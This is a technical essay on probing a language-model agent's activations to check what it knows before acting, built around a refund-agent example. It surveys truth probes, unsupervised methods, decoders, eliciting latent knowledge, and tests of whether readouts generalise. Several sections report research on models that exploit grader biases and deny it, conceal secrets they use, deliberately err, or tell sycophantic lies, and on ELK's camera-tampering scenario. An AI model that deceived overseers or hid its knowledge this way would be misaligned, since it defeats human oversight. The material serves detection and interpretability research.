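Having several agents doesn't by itself cause the problem, although Belardinelli and colleagues suggest at one point that it does. Finkbeiner and Siber prove that model checking is decidable for their logic, which has many agents but no common knowledge operator. *Model checking an Epistemic μ-calculus with Synchronous and Perfect Recall Semantics* (Bozianu, Dima and Enea, 2013) identifies another decidable case, in which one agent observes everything the other observes. If a coordinator reads all of a sub-agent's messages, for example, their common knowledge is what the sub-agent knows. The clock semantics also avoids the problem. Huang and van der Meyden showed in 2011 that model checking under it stays within PSPACE even with common knowledge, because the same set of states possible at each time can be used for every agent.

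*Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (van der Meyden and Patra, 2015) proves that adding probability makes model checking undecidable again under synchronous perfect recall when the temporal operators reach indefinitely far into the future. A shop that replaces "knows" with "is at least 95% certain" could face an undecidable problem if its conversations have no maximum length. Ending every conversation after, say, 50 tool events would make the problem decidable, with or without common knowledge, because a finite model then has only finitely many histories to check.

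## Choosing and training the readout

The shop has decided what it means by "knows", which parts of the system count as the agent, and when to check. It still needs a readout, a procedure that takes the model's activations just before the refund call and outputs whether the item was returned. Readouts differ in the labels they need for training and in how much of the answer they compute themselves instead of reading it from the activations.

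### Logistic regression

The simplest option is the linear probe from earlier, score = σ(d·h + b). Logistic regression picks d and b to minimise

loss = −Σ [y log(score) + (1 − y) log(1 − score)]

where y is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one, and the sum runs over the training set. Confident mistakes are expensive. A false sentence that scores 0.99 adds 4.6 to the loss, while one that scores 0.6 adds 0.9.

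What the probe learns depends on the labels. The shop could append "The item was returned." to its own transcripts and label each one by checking whether the item is on the shelf. Suppose 50 transcripts give nearly the same activations, and the item is back in 49 of them. A score of 0.98 minimises the loss on those transcripts. This is roughly the degree of belief that Zamir and Moses define, so the probe can find it even if the agent has no opinion about the parcel. Alternatively, the shop could train on sentences unrelated to parcels, such as statements about cities, in the hope that the model represents its view of the refund in the same way as its view of those statements. That probe is a better candidate for detecting what the model believes, if it still works on parcels.

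### Difference of means

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, propose a method that needs no optimisation. Average the activations of the true sentences to get μ⁺, average those of the false sentences to get μ⁻, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, score = σ(θ·h)

They first shift the activations so that the overall average is zero. A numerical example shows why they prefer θ to the direction from logistic regression. Suppose a returned item moves the activations by (1, 0) and a missing one by (−1, 0), while the customer's tone moves them along (1, 1).

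| Customer's tone | Activations, item back | Activations, item missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | (−1, −2) | (−3, −2) |
| Neutral | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Confident | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |

The two averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so θ = (2, 0), which points along the truth direction. Logistic regression points along (1, −1) instead, because the first number minus the second is 1 in every true case and −1 in every false one. It classifies all six cases correctly by cancelling the tone. The difference of means misclassifies two, the hesitant customer who returned the item and the confident one who didn't.

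So the best direction for classifying may differ from the direction in which the model represents truth. Marks and Tegmark offer a correction for classifying, score = σ(θ·Σ⁻¹h), where the matrix Σ describes how activations vary among sentences with the same truth value. They prove that, given unlimited data and equal variation in both classes, this gives the same direction as logistic regression. They use it only on sentences of the kind the probe was trained on, because features such as tone might vary differently in other sentences.

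The uncorrected θ, which is the difference of means, is more useful for changing what the model does. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark took directions learned from sentences about cities and added them to the activations of false statements about Spanish words. The difference of means moved the model's output 77% of the way to its output for true statements, compared with 13% for logistic regression. In the 70B model, the figures were 58% and 55%, and logistic regression was better at making the model classify true statements as false.

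They also looked for where the model stores information about whether a whole sentence is true. They copied activations from a prompt with "Toronto" into one with "Chicago", one position at a time, and checked which copies changed the model's answer on whether the city is in Canada. The positions that mattered were the city's name, the last word of the sentence, its full stop, and the end of the prompt. A shop using such a probe should therefore keep the full stop in "The item was returned." and read the activations there, though the largest model showed this pattern less regularly.

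The training sentences also need care. In the city sentences, truth correlated strongly with how probable LLaMA-2-70B found the text (0.85), so a probe could have learned either. Adding "not" reversed the correlation (−0.63), because the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. A shop should likewise include transcripts in which the obvious answer is wrong. Marks and Tegmark say that even with such data, their simple, uncontroversial sentences cannot separate truth from features such as "commonly believed".

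### Contrast-consistent search

Both methods need someone who knows the right answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by using the fact that a question cannot have both "yes" and "no" as its answer. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), makes two copies of each question, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first group and the average "No" activation from the second, since otherwise the probe could simply learn which word came last. A linear probe then gives the two copies scores p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the sum of two losses:

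consistency = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Scores of p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 give a consistency loss of 0.01 and a confidence loss of 0.04, for a total of 0.05. The confidence loss discourages the probe from scoring everything 0.5, which would be perfectly consistent but gives a total loss of 0.25. The final answer averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which here gives 0.85. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves both losses unchanged, so training doesn't determine whether 0.85 means "yes" or "no". Burns and colleagues reported accuracy using whichever interpretation scored higher, and suggest that sentences joined by "and" could identify the correct one without labels.

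Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. Adding examples with wrong answers to the prompt cut the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but didn't reduce the accuracy of CCS on the same model.

But many things other than knowledge are also consistent in this way, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains the word "urgent", let h be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both losses zero.

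This shows that such probes exist but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested that experimentally. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Every unsupervised method they tried fell to chance at telling good reviews from bad, and many CCS probes predicted the added word perfectly. When they inserted a sentence giving the opinion of someone called Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. In a subtler test, the prompt described only Alice's general attitude. Almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the relevant topic, and they differed from the others only in their random starting values.

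For the refund agent, the customer has the same role as Alice. Nearly every transcript contains a claim that the item is on its way back, and a CCS probe might learn to report that claim. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes this weakness to the normalisation step, which removes the most prominent difference between the two copies but leaves the next most prominent. The four kinds of probe compared in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) all learn from labels. The shop can get labels by checking its shelves, so it has little reason to use an unsupervised probe.

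### Readouts that return structured facts

A customer may have two orders, one returned and one still in transit. An agent relying on a probe that detects "returned" somewhere in the conversation could approve a refund for the wrong order. A readout that outputs a structured proposition, such as returned(order 17), would be better.

An early version appears in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021). The paper's probe uses a language model to turn a proposition such as "the door is locked" into a vector e, and averages the activations where the text describes the door into a vector a. It then computes a score of the form e·Wa, where W is a matrix learned in training. Because the proposition is an input, the same W can be used for many propositions. Andreas's slides on the work report that even in the best case the probe recovered complete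 states only 64.1% of the time, in tasks most people would find very simple.

Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt used a different method in 2024, propositional probes, which Chalmers counts among the existing work on interpreting models through propositions. A set of probes runs at every token and identifies names, countries, occupations and so on. A second step determines which of them belong together by comparing the activations of two tokens s and t with a formula of the form hₛ·Mhₜ. The matrix M restricts the comparison to a small subspace in which the model seems to encode such pairings. If "Anna" and "Italy" match in that subspace, the method outputs the proposition that Anna lives in Italy.

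*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) finds that this subspace resembles a grid. One direction encodes the entity a word belongs to, numbered in order of first mention, and another encodes the relation. If a conversation gives the status and then the price of each of two orders, the second order's price would be in cell [2, 2]. A readout could use the first index to check that "returned" belongs to order 17.

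A shop probably cannot read the status of every order from one token. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B stories about objects moving between boxes and trained 100 probes, one per object. The final token did not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes. The paper also warns that such probes can look better than they are. If a story mentions 21 objects and a box holds three of them, probes that always answer "not present" are right 18 times out of 21. The shop should therefore read at several positions or ask about one order at a time.

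### Trained decoders

A trained decoder is a language model that receives activations h and a question in ordinary English, and writes an answer. Training adjusts it to maximise

Σ log P(answer | h, question)

over examples with known answers. LatentQA (2024) and Activation Oracles (2026) are two such systems. The shop could ask a decoder about returns, breaches and patients' names without building three probes.

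The drawback is that the decoder can compute answers itself. The activations almost always determine the context, so a capable decoder could in principle recover the number 8,633 from them and factor it, although the agent never did. Its answer would then be evidence only of what follows from the agent's information. A linear probe is much less able to do this. Anyone who uses a decoder should at least compare it with a model that reads only the transcript. If the two do equally well, the decoder's answers are no evidence that the agent has worked anything out.

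*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison of this kind. It trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, instead of a separate decoder. The adapter is off while the model works and is then switched on so that the model reviews its own conduct. The method was tested on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that exploits invented biases in the system that grades its answers, and that never admits this when asked. The best reviewer caught 96.6% of the responses that exploited a bias and cleared 95.3% of those that didn't. An ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the text caught 46.1%. That copy wasn't trained as a reviewer, so access to the model's internals may not explain the whole gap. But in some reviews the model named the particular invented bias, which is hard to explain from the text alone.

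In the most accurate versions, the adapter also reprocesses the earlier text, which changes the activations it is supposed to review. When Dietz and colleagues left those activations unchanged, overall accuracy fell from 96.0% to 84.8% or 87.3%, depending on the training data. The less accurate version is still better suited to a knowledge requirement, because it reads the state the agent was actually in.

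### Eliciting latent knowledge

A readout trained on labelled cases learns only from cases that people can check. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) concerns cases that people can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, imagine an AI that guards a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose video looks best. Some plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor forecasts the reassuring video correctly because it has predicted the tampering, so in some sense it knows that the diamond is gone.

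Christiano and colleagues propose adding a reporter, an extra output that takes the predictor's internal state and a question and returns an answer. People train it on scenes simple enough that they are sure what happened. Write s for the predictor's state, o for what a person can see (the video and the plan) and q for the question. At least two reporters fit this training:

- The direct translator computes T(s, q). It translates the predictor's own picture of the scene into human terms.
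- The human simulator computes H(o, q). It works out what a person would answer after seeing o.

In every training scene the person is right, so T and H give the same answers and have the same loss. Their answers differ only when a plan would fool the person, and no training scene includes such a plan. If the people labelling the scenes make mistakes, training even favours H, the human simulator, because it copies those mistakes.

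The same split could arise in a refund agent. Suppose a forged warehouse message says that an item has been returned, and the model's activations encode that the sender's address is wrong, but a clerk reading the transcript would miss this. If clerks label the training set from transcripts, a readout that predicts the clerk's verdict will match the labels perfectly, and the agent will then approve the refund. The shop can avoid this by including some forgeries in the training set and labelling each example by checking whether the item is on the shelf. Nobody could check the true outcome in this way for a break-in so skilful that no investigator would find it.

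Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better labels. The person who planned a deception could label it, since the planner knows what others would miss. But a reporter that reasons in human terms as well as possible would also find that deception, so it would match the label and still fail on tampering that relies on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach people that physics, but the predictor may have learned more in training than the assistants can explain with similar resources. People could even adopt the predictor's model of the world, but the best model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond". *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, identifies the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

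Another proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state, because the human simulator ignores most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a bad reporter could still earn this reward. It could use the state as a source of random numbers, pick one of the possible worlds consistent with what a person can see, and answer every question as if that world were actual. Its answers would vary with the state and be consistent with each other, but they would not describe what the predictor knows.

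### Models trained to err or to withhold

These worst-case arguments show that training might produce a human simulator, but not that it usually does. To find out what happens in practice, researchers have built models that encode information they don't output.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and Belrose, 2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. Linear probes could recover the correct answer from the activations even when the output was wrong. This is encouraging for a shop whose agent might misreport what it has read. The experiment is a mild version of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), though, because the experimenters know every answer and the errors follow a simple rule.

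In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a fact and deny knowing it. One kept a secret word, one followed a hidden instruction, and one tailored its advice to the user's gender. A smaller model then tried to guess the secret with help from various techniques. According to the paper's summary, the best technique in all settings was a black-box one, which used only the model's text input and output. On direct questions, black-box techniques succeeded over 90% of the time for the hidden instruction and the user's gender, but every technique was largely ineffective for the secret word.

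Techniques that read activations helped less. Cywiński and colleagues plausibly suggest that a model can refuse to answer without representing the secret, so its activations often don't contain it. The model then has dispositional but not occurrent knowledge of the secret, which is a problem for a secrecy rule. A clinic that runs a probe while its agent declines to name a patient may find nothing, even though the agent could use the name a moment later. Truth probes like Marks and Tegmark's were not tested and might do better. The models are also a little artificial. In an earlier draft, training had left such strong traces in the activations that reading them worked unrealistically well, until the experimenters mixed in unrelated conversations.

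### From answers to an accessibility relation

If someone solved ELK completely, the shop would have a function A that takes the agent's state and a question and outputs the honest answer, which is "yes", "no" or "don't know". Just before a refund, the shop could use A to determine whether X returned is true. But A's answer covers only the state it is given, and whether K returned is true also depends on other situations.

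One can try to build the missing relation from A's yes-set, as described earlier, by linking each situation to those where everything A affirms is true. This gives a satisfactory K, one that agrees with A's answers, only with further assumptions:

| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Someone has listed the possible situations | There is nothing for the relation to link |
| The questions cover everything relevant that the agent knows | The relation includes situations the agent has ruled out |
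| A affirms whatever is true in every listed situation that fits its other answers, and at least one situation fits | K credits the agent with conclusions it has not drawn or, if no situation fits, with everything |
| Whatever A affirms is true, in every situation | Factivity fails |
| A affirms the same sentences in all situations that the relation links | Either introspection principle can fail |

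A solution to ELK might satisfy the second assumption, but it does not guarantee the fourth, because an honest answer can be false. If the agent believes a false return record, A's honest answer is a false "yes". Christiano and colleagues would not count this as a failure, since they look for cases where the model answers wrongly despite knowing the right answer.

Once the shop has listed the situations, as the first assumption allows, it can define K by which situations leave the agent in the same state, without using A. That K would still count the agent as knowing the factors of 8,633 even if the agent had not worked them out, whereas A would output "don't know" in that case.

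## Testing whether the readout tracks truth outside its training data

Any readout the shop trains will probably do well on transcripts like those in its training set. The shop also needs it to work on new product lines, with customers who write in French, and in hour-long conversations. Good results on familiar transcripts are weak evidence that it will, because in any set of sentences that people can label, truth correlates with many other properties, and the readout may be tracking one of those instead.

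Herrmann and Levinstein designed their four criteria for a belief-like representation with this problem in mind:

- Accuracy: the readout is mostly right about sentences on which the model ought to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the scores of logically related sentences fit together, and rewording a sentence doesn't change its score.
- Uniformity: the same readout works on every subject.
- Use: the model relies on the representation when it produces its output, which only experiments that alter the activations can establish.

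They argue that accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use are each insufficient alone. Accuracy can be tested only on settled claims, where "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and "accepted by the scientific community", so a readout of either property would score perfectly. Coherence is an even weaker test, since "true in world w" is coherent for any world w, including a fictional one. Uniformity does not require truth at all, because a readout of sentence length works the same way on every subject. Use is not enough either, as models use many representations that are not beliefs, such as whether a noun is plural.

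### Accuracy on the right cases

Herrmann and Levinstein ask for accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. They considered asking for reasonable beliefs instead, but decided that reasonableness is too hard to check. If the refund agent has good reason to believe a false record, its belief is reasonable but inaccurate. The shop should label every test transcript with both what the context supports and where the item actually is. Comparing the probe's output with the first label tests whether the probe finds the agent's belief, and comparing it with the second measures how often a "yes" breaks soundness.

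Most studies of probes report AUROC (or AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false sentence above every true one. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the threshold used in practice. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect models' trust, fitted a truth direction once on Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged in 15 models. On 200 held-out statements, the AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, with a median of 0.96. But at a threshold that let through 1% of false statements, the direction accepted only half of the true ones in the median model. When the threshold let through 5% of false statements, it accepted 76% of the true ones.

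Suppose the refund probe did equally well on 1,000 requests, 900 of them for items that are back and 100 for items that are not. The stricter threshold would pass 450 of the 900 and about one of the 100. The looser threshold would pass 684 of the 900 and about five of the 100.

Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest testing claims that no model could have an opinion about, such as that the Milky Way contains an even number of stars. The shop's equivalent is a transcript in which nobody has looked up the order. Most items may well be back by the time customers write in. A probe that has learned this pattern will give such transcripts a high score, even though the agent has no information about the parcel.

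### Coherence under negation and rewording

The shop can test whether the scores are coherent without checking its shelves. If "The item was returned" scores 0.9 and "The item was not returned" scores 0.7, at least one score is wrong, because the two should add up to about 1. "The item was returned and the order was paid by card" should not score higher than either half. "The item is back with the shop" should score about the same as "The item was returned".

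Probes have failed even the simplest of these tests. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks to classify statements on six topics as true or false, and tested each one on a topic left out of its training. Accuracy was high, but none of the statements contained negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had trained on other negated sentences.

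Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show that whether a probe generalizes to a new sentence form depends on its layer. They trained a linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,116 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new sentences of the same form. On negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, which means they almost always scored false sentences as more likely to be true than true ones. Probes from the middle layers did well on both forms.

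A model that Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed in 2024 accounts for the reversal. Let τ be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. Then, approximately,

activation = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average for sentences of that form, t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction along which "not" swaps the true and false sentences. Among plain sentences, the true and false averages differ by 2(t_G + t_P), so this is the direction a difference-of-means probe finds. Among negated sentences, they differ by 2(t_G − t_P). If the probe trained on plain sentences scores the negated ones, the true ones beat the false ones on average by

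2(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

before σ. This is negative whenever t_P is longer than t_G. At layer 7, Poulis and colleagues found that t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and t_G about 10%. The two were level at layer 12, and t_G took over in the middle layers. (Their probes used logistic regression, so the formula fits them only roughly.)

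The early layers may encode something like "Paris and France go together", which makes a plain sentence true and a negated one false. Likewise, an early-layer probe for the refund agent could respond to a link between the order and the word "returned", and give "The item was not returned" a high score when the item has been returned.

Training on equal numbers of plain and negated sentences cancels t_P in the formula, and *Social Priors* trained its direction on such a balanced set. It also scored negated versions of its test claims. Negation should lower the scores of claims the model accepts and raise the scores of claims it rejects. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* proposes that success on negation depends more on the language model than on the probe, so balanced training may be enough for some models but not others.

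When a probe fails, the fault may lie in the probe or in the activations. To tell which, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on the altered sentences as well as testing on them. With Llama 3.1 8B, the retrained probes did as well on negated sentences as on plain ones, so the activations contained the answer and the earlier probes had missed it. If a retrained probe still fails, more training data of that kind is unlikely to help.

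Other changes hurt the probes more. Haller and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged the word order to imitate Yoda's speech, and translated sentences into French and Spanish. They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the resulting text was to the model. Perplexity is 20 if the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 20, and higher if the probabilities are lower. In that model, AUROC started at 0.96 or above on simple true-or-false statements and fell steadily as perplexity rose. The decline was just as steep on questions that the model answered correctly. Translation also lowered AUROC, although it barely raised perplexity. Some of that loss might come from mistakes by the translation software. The decline was steepest in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and almost absent in Gemma-3 4B.

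The shop is better placed than these results suggest, because it writes the test sentence itself and can keep to "The item was returned." It can't control its customers' spelling or language, so it should vary those in the transcripts.

### Uniformity across subjects and prompts

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that models have both general truth directions and directions specific to one domain, which would explain why some studies find that probes transfer well and others find that they fail badly. It reports that the similarity between two probes' directions, adjusted for how the activations vary, predicts almost exactly how well one will work on the other's domain (R² of at least 0.95). It also finds that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, moves "sycophantic lying" further from other kinds of falsehood in the model's representations.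 This is worrying for customer service agents, because a probe trained on facts about cities may miss cases where the agent falsely tells customers what they want to hear, such as that their refund is on its way.

Probes are also less reliable when the answer takes several steps to work out. Poulis and colleagues tested sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on these sentences reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on a two-city version reached only 0.57 on the five-city sentences, perhaps because the model can solve the two-city version by checking each city separately, without counting. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic with one or two operations did poorly on three. The longer problems also had longer sentences, which could explain part of the decline, and the largest model tested had only 9 billion parameters.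 Still, a shop that trained its probe on single-item orders shouldn't trust it on "All five items in order 17 were returned". The shop can instead use the probe on one item at a time and combine the answers in ordinary code.

The prompt's format also matters. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each sentence, the best directions for simple facts became almost orthogonal to the ones for bare sentences, and probes trained on bare sentences lost much of their accuracy at some layers. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe trained on raw text transferred better to the same kind of statement in a chat format, with an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B. The two studies used different models, layers and formats, so we can't tell from either how well a probe will work in the shop's prompt. Testing in the exact format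 the agent uses takes little work and avoids having to guess.

### What the preceding text does to the score

A probe for the refund agent has to respond to context, since the only evidence about the parcel is there. The difficulty is to get it to respond to the right part. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured this with science questions, each preceded by statements that supported or contradicted a proposed answer. They call the change in score that these premises cause the premise effect. They then swapped in unrelated premises, or random characters, and divided the resulting change by the premise effect:

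error = |score with irrelevant text − score alone| ÷ |premise effect|

If the database reply raises the score for "The item was returned" from 0.50 to 0.80, and an unrelated message about delivery times raises it from 0.50 to 0.77, the error is 0.27 ÷ 0.30 = 0.9. A good probe would have an error near 0.

In Llama2-7b, the most accurate logistic regression probe trained without premises was right 93% of the time, but its error was 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated premises, meaning that irrelevant text changed its score about as much as the evidence did. Training with the premises present raised accuracy only to 96% but cut the errors to 0.52 and 0.58. This is a good reason to train the refund probe on whole transcripts, though the remaining errors are still large.

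Schouten and colleagues also labelled some premises "incorrect". A model could accept that label, or ignore it and rely on its own estimate of whether the premise is true. In its later layers, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B tended to accept the label more than the base version did. An agent with this tendency may represent an item as returned because a customer firmly asserted that it was.

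Long conversations can reverse a probe's answers. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B using yes-or-no questions. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should give wrong answers, the probe scored the false answers as factual after a few exchanges. The probe had apparently learned which answer was expected of the model. To remove this confusion, they retrained it with opposite-day examples labelled according to the facts.

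The new probe still reversed in conversations where the model argued that it was conscious or claimed spiritual powers, but only on questions about the conversation's topic. It kept its accuracy on general science. Replaying a script the model hadn't written had a similar effect. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much smaller effect.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model is playing a role that the conversation sets up. The model may also have been persuaded, in which case the probe measures its belief correctly. The difference hardly matters when the score decides whether an agent may issue a refund, because in either case a high score doesn't reliably indicate where the item is. A shop could miss this failure if it tests its probe mid-conversation only on general facts, so it has to include questions about the return.

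*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tests sentences that are neither true nor false. Some are about places from fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") and others are about invented places ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). In 21 models, the researchers trained a probe to separate true sentences from all others. They then relabelled one group of the neither-true-nor-false sentences as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many true sentences it no longer classified as true. The median loss was below 2% for cities, 4% for medical treatments and 8% for word definitions.

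They also put 100 such sentences in the prompt and asked the models themselves about true statements. With invented cities in the prompt, the median model stopped calling just over half of the true statements true, compared with 27% or less for fictional cities. The invented names matched the letter patterns of either the real or the fictional names, so odd spelling probably doesn't explain the difference. The two experiments are compatible because relabelling moves the probe's boundary without changing the activations, whereas adding text to the prompt changes them. A probe that is stable under relabelling may therefore still be unreliable in a strange conversation.

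In the shop, too, a sentence like "The item was returned" is arguably neither true nor false if the order number doesn't exist or the purchase was a download. The shop should label these cases "not true", since no refund for a return should follow. It can then relabel them, as Dies and colleagues did, to see how much its other results depend on that choice.

### Controls

A random-label control shows how much of a probe's performance comes from memorisation. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, more than the 1,116 training sentences that Poulis and colleagues used, so a linear probe could probably fit any labels on those sentences perfectly, and its accuracy on them is not evidence that it tracks truth. The shop should give each order a random label, use that label in all of the order's transcripts, and retrain the probe. The retrained probe should do no better than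 chance on test transcripts. If it does better, the training and test sets share orders, and the probe has learned to recognise them.

A text-only baseline is a classifier that sees the transcript but not the activations, and it helps detect when a probe's accuracy could come from wording alone. Schouten and colleagues found this problem in a second dataset, where the wording of a statement often indicates whether it fits the premise. One of their probes was right 63% of the time on this dataset while hardly responding to the premises. The shop's transcripts could have the same problem, since customers whose items are back may write shorter and friendlier messages. As with trained decoders, the probe's accuracy means little if a classifier that only counts words does as well. A strong text-only classifier that reads the database reply will also do well, so the most informative transcripts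 are those where the word-counting classifier fails.

Testing a probe on held-out topics helps show whether it has merely learned the vocabulary of its training set. The shop should hold out a whole product category and a whole month, because a random tenth of the transcripts would contain the same products, warehouses and phrases as the rest. Even this test can miss a gap that all the topics share, as they did in Azaria and Mitchell's data.

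### Rival readings of a high score

A probe that passes these controls might still track something close to truth, such as likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the sentence. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how likelihood and truth could become linked. In its data, true statements appear alongside other true statements and false ones alongside false ones, so a model that distinguishes them predicts the next words better. The paper's one-layer transformer developed a truth direction for this reason. Such a direction might partly encode whether a document is reliable, not whether one sentence in it is true. To separate likelihood from truth, the shop can compute the probability the model assigns to "The item was returned." in each transcript and pick pairs in which the more probable sentence is the false one.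 A probe that tracks likelihood will get these pairs backwards.

Plausibility differs slightly from likelihood, because a false sentence can fit a story well without being a likely next sentence. For example, a customer might say they returned an item and describe the queue at the post office, the receipt and the tracking number, but the warehouse then records the parcel as empty. Another customer might send a clumsy, inconsistent message about a return, and the warehouse records that item as on the shelf. A probe that tracks plausibility would score the first customer's claim higher, even though only the second customer's claim is true.

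A third possibility is that the probe tracks what people say or believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested this by training a second probe to separate falsehoods that people of a past era believed from falsehoods they didn't. The second probe's direction was nearly orthogonal to the truth probe's. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because two nearly orthogonal directions can both separate true sentences from false ones. The probes of Poulis and colleagues did so with and without a question in the prompt. Cases where what people say or believe differs from the truth are better evidence. For the shop, these are transcripts in which the customer's claim contradicts the record.

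The probe might also track the answer the agent is supposed to give. The shop can adapt the opposite-day test by instructing the agent to tell every customer that the return is still being processed. The score for an item with a clear return record should stay high.

### A minimum test set for the refund probe

The main part of the test set covers the combinations of database record, customer's claim and test sentence wording. The shop should use transcripts in which someone has checked that the record is right. Some combinations will be rare, and the shop may have to write those transcripts by hand. Each of the last three columns gives the expected score for a probe that tracks a different thing.

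| Record | Customer's claim | Test sentence | Truth | Customer's claim | Record, ignoring "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | Sent it back | "was returned" | High | High | High |
| Returned | Sent it back | "was not returned" | Low | Low | High |
| Returned | Still has it | "was returned" | High | Low | High |
| Returned | Still has it | "was not returned" | Low | High | High |
| Not returned | Sent it back | "was returned" | Low | High | Low |
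| Not returned | Sent it back | "was not returned" | High | Low | Low |
| Not returned | Still has it | "was returned" | Low | Low | Low |
| Not returned | Still has it | "was not returned" | High | High | Low |

If each row has the same number of examples, a probe that tracks the customer's claim rather than the truth is right exactly half the time, and so is one that ignores "not". Both could score very well on an ordinary sample of transcripts, where most claims are honest and every test sentence is "The item was returned".

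The shop should then add:

- transcripts with no lookup, which should not score high;
- copies of the core transcripts with an unrelated message added, with typos, and in each language its customers use;
- copies in which the customer has argued about the return for 20 or more messages;
- conversations about two orders, only one of them returned;
- a product category and a month that the training set left out;
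- pairs in which the false sentence is the more probable one;
- the random-label and text-only controls.

Transcripts with false records belong in a separate count, because errors on them measure the shop's records and not its probe.

The size of the set depends mainly on how many wrong refunds the shop can accept. If the probe wrongly says "yes" for 1% of missing items, there is about a 5% chance that it makes no mistakes on 300 of them (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Finding no mistakes in 300 independent cases is therefore reasonable evidence that the error rate is below 1%, but only for cases like those 300. The shop should report each group separately, because 20 failures in long arguments would barely change an average over thousands of easy transcripts.

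## Testing whether the agent uses what the readout finds

Even a probe that passes all these tests may detect something that has no influence on the agent. The refund may depend instead on how politely the customer asked, for example. Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth criterion, use, rules this out by requiring the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief.

### Information that may not be the agent's

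Sometimes a probe's result depends on information that the agent doesn't have. Suppose the warehouse answers queries with codes, and R7 means that the item is on the shelf, but the agent hasn't been told this. If the shop labels its training transcripts by checking the shelves, the probe will learn to associate R7 with returned items and score them high. The probe reads the code from the activations but learns its meaning from the labels.

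The test sentence can also change what the probe finds. When the shop appends "The item was returned." to a copy of the transcript, the model has to process that sentence and may compare it with the record for the first time. The agent's actual run never includes the sentence, so the comparison may never happen there. A probe that reads the last token before the refund call, with nothing appended, avoids this problem, but the shop has to train it for that position.

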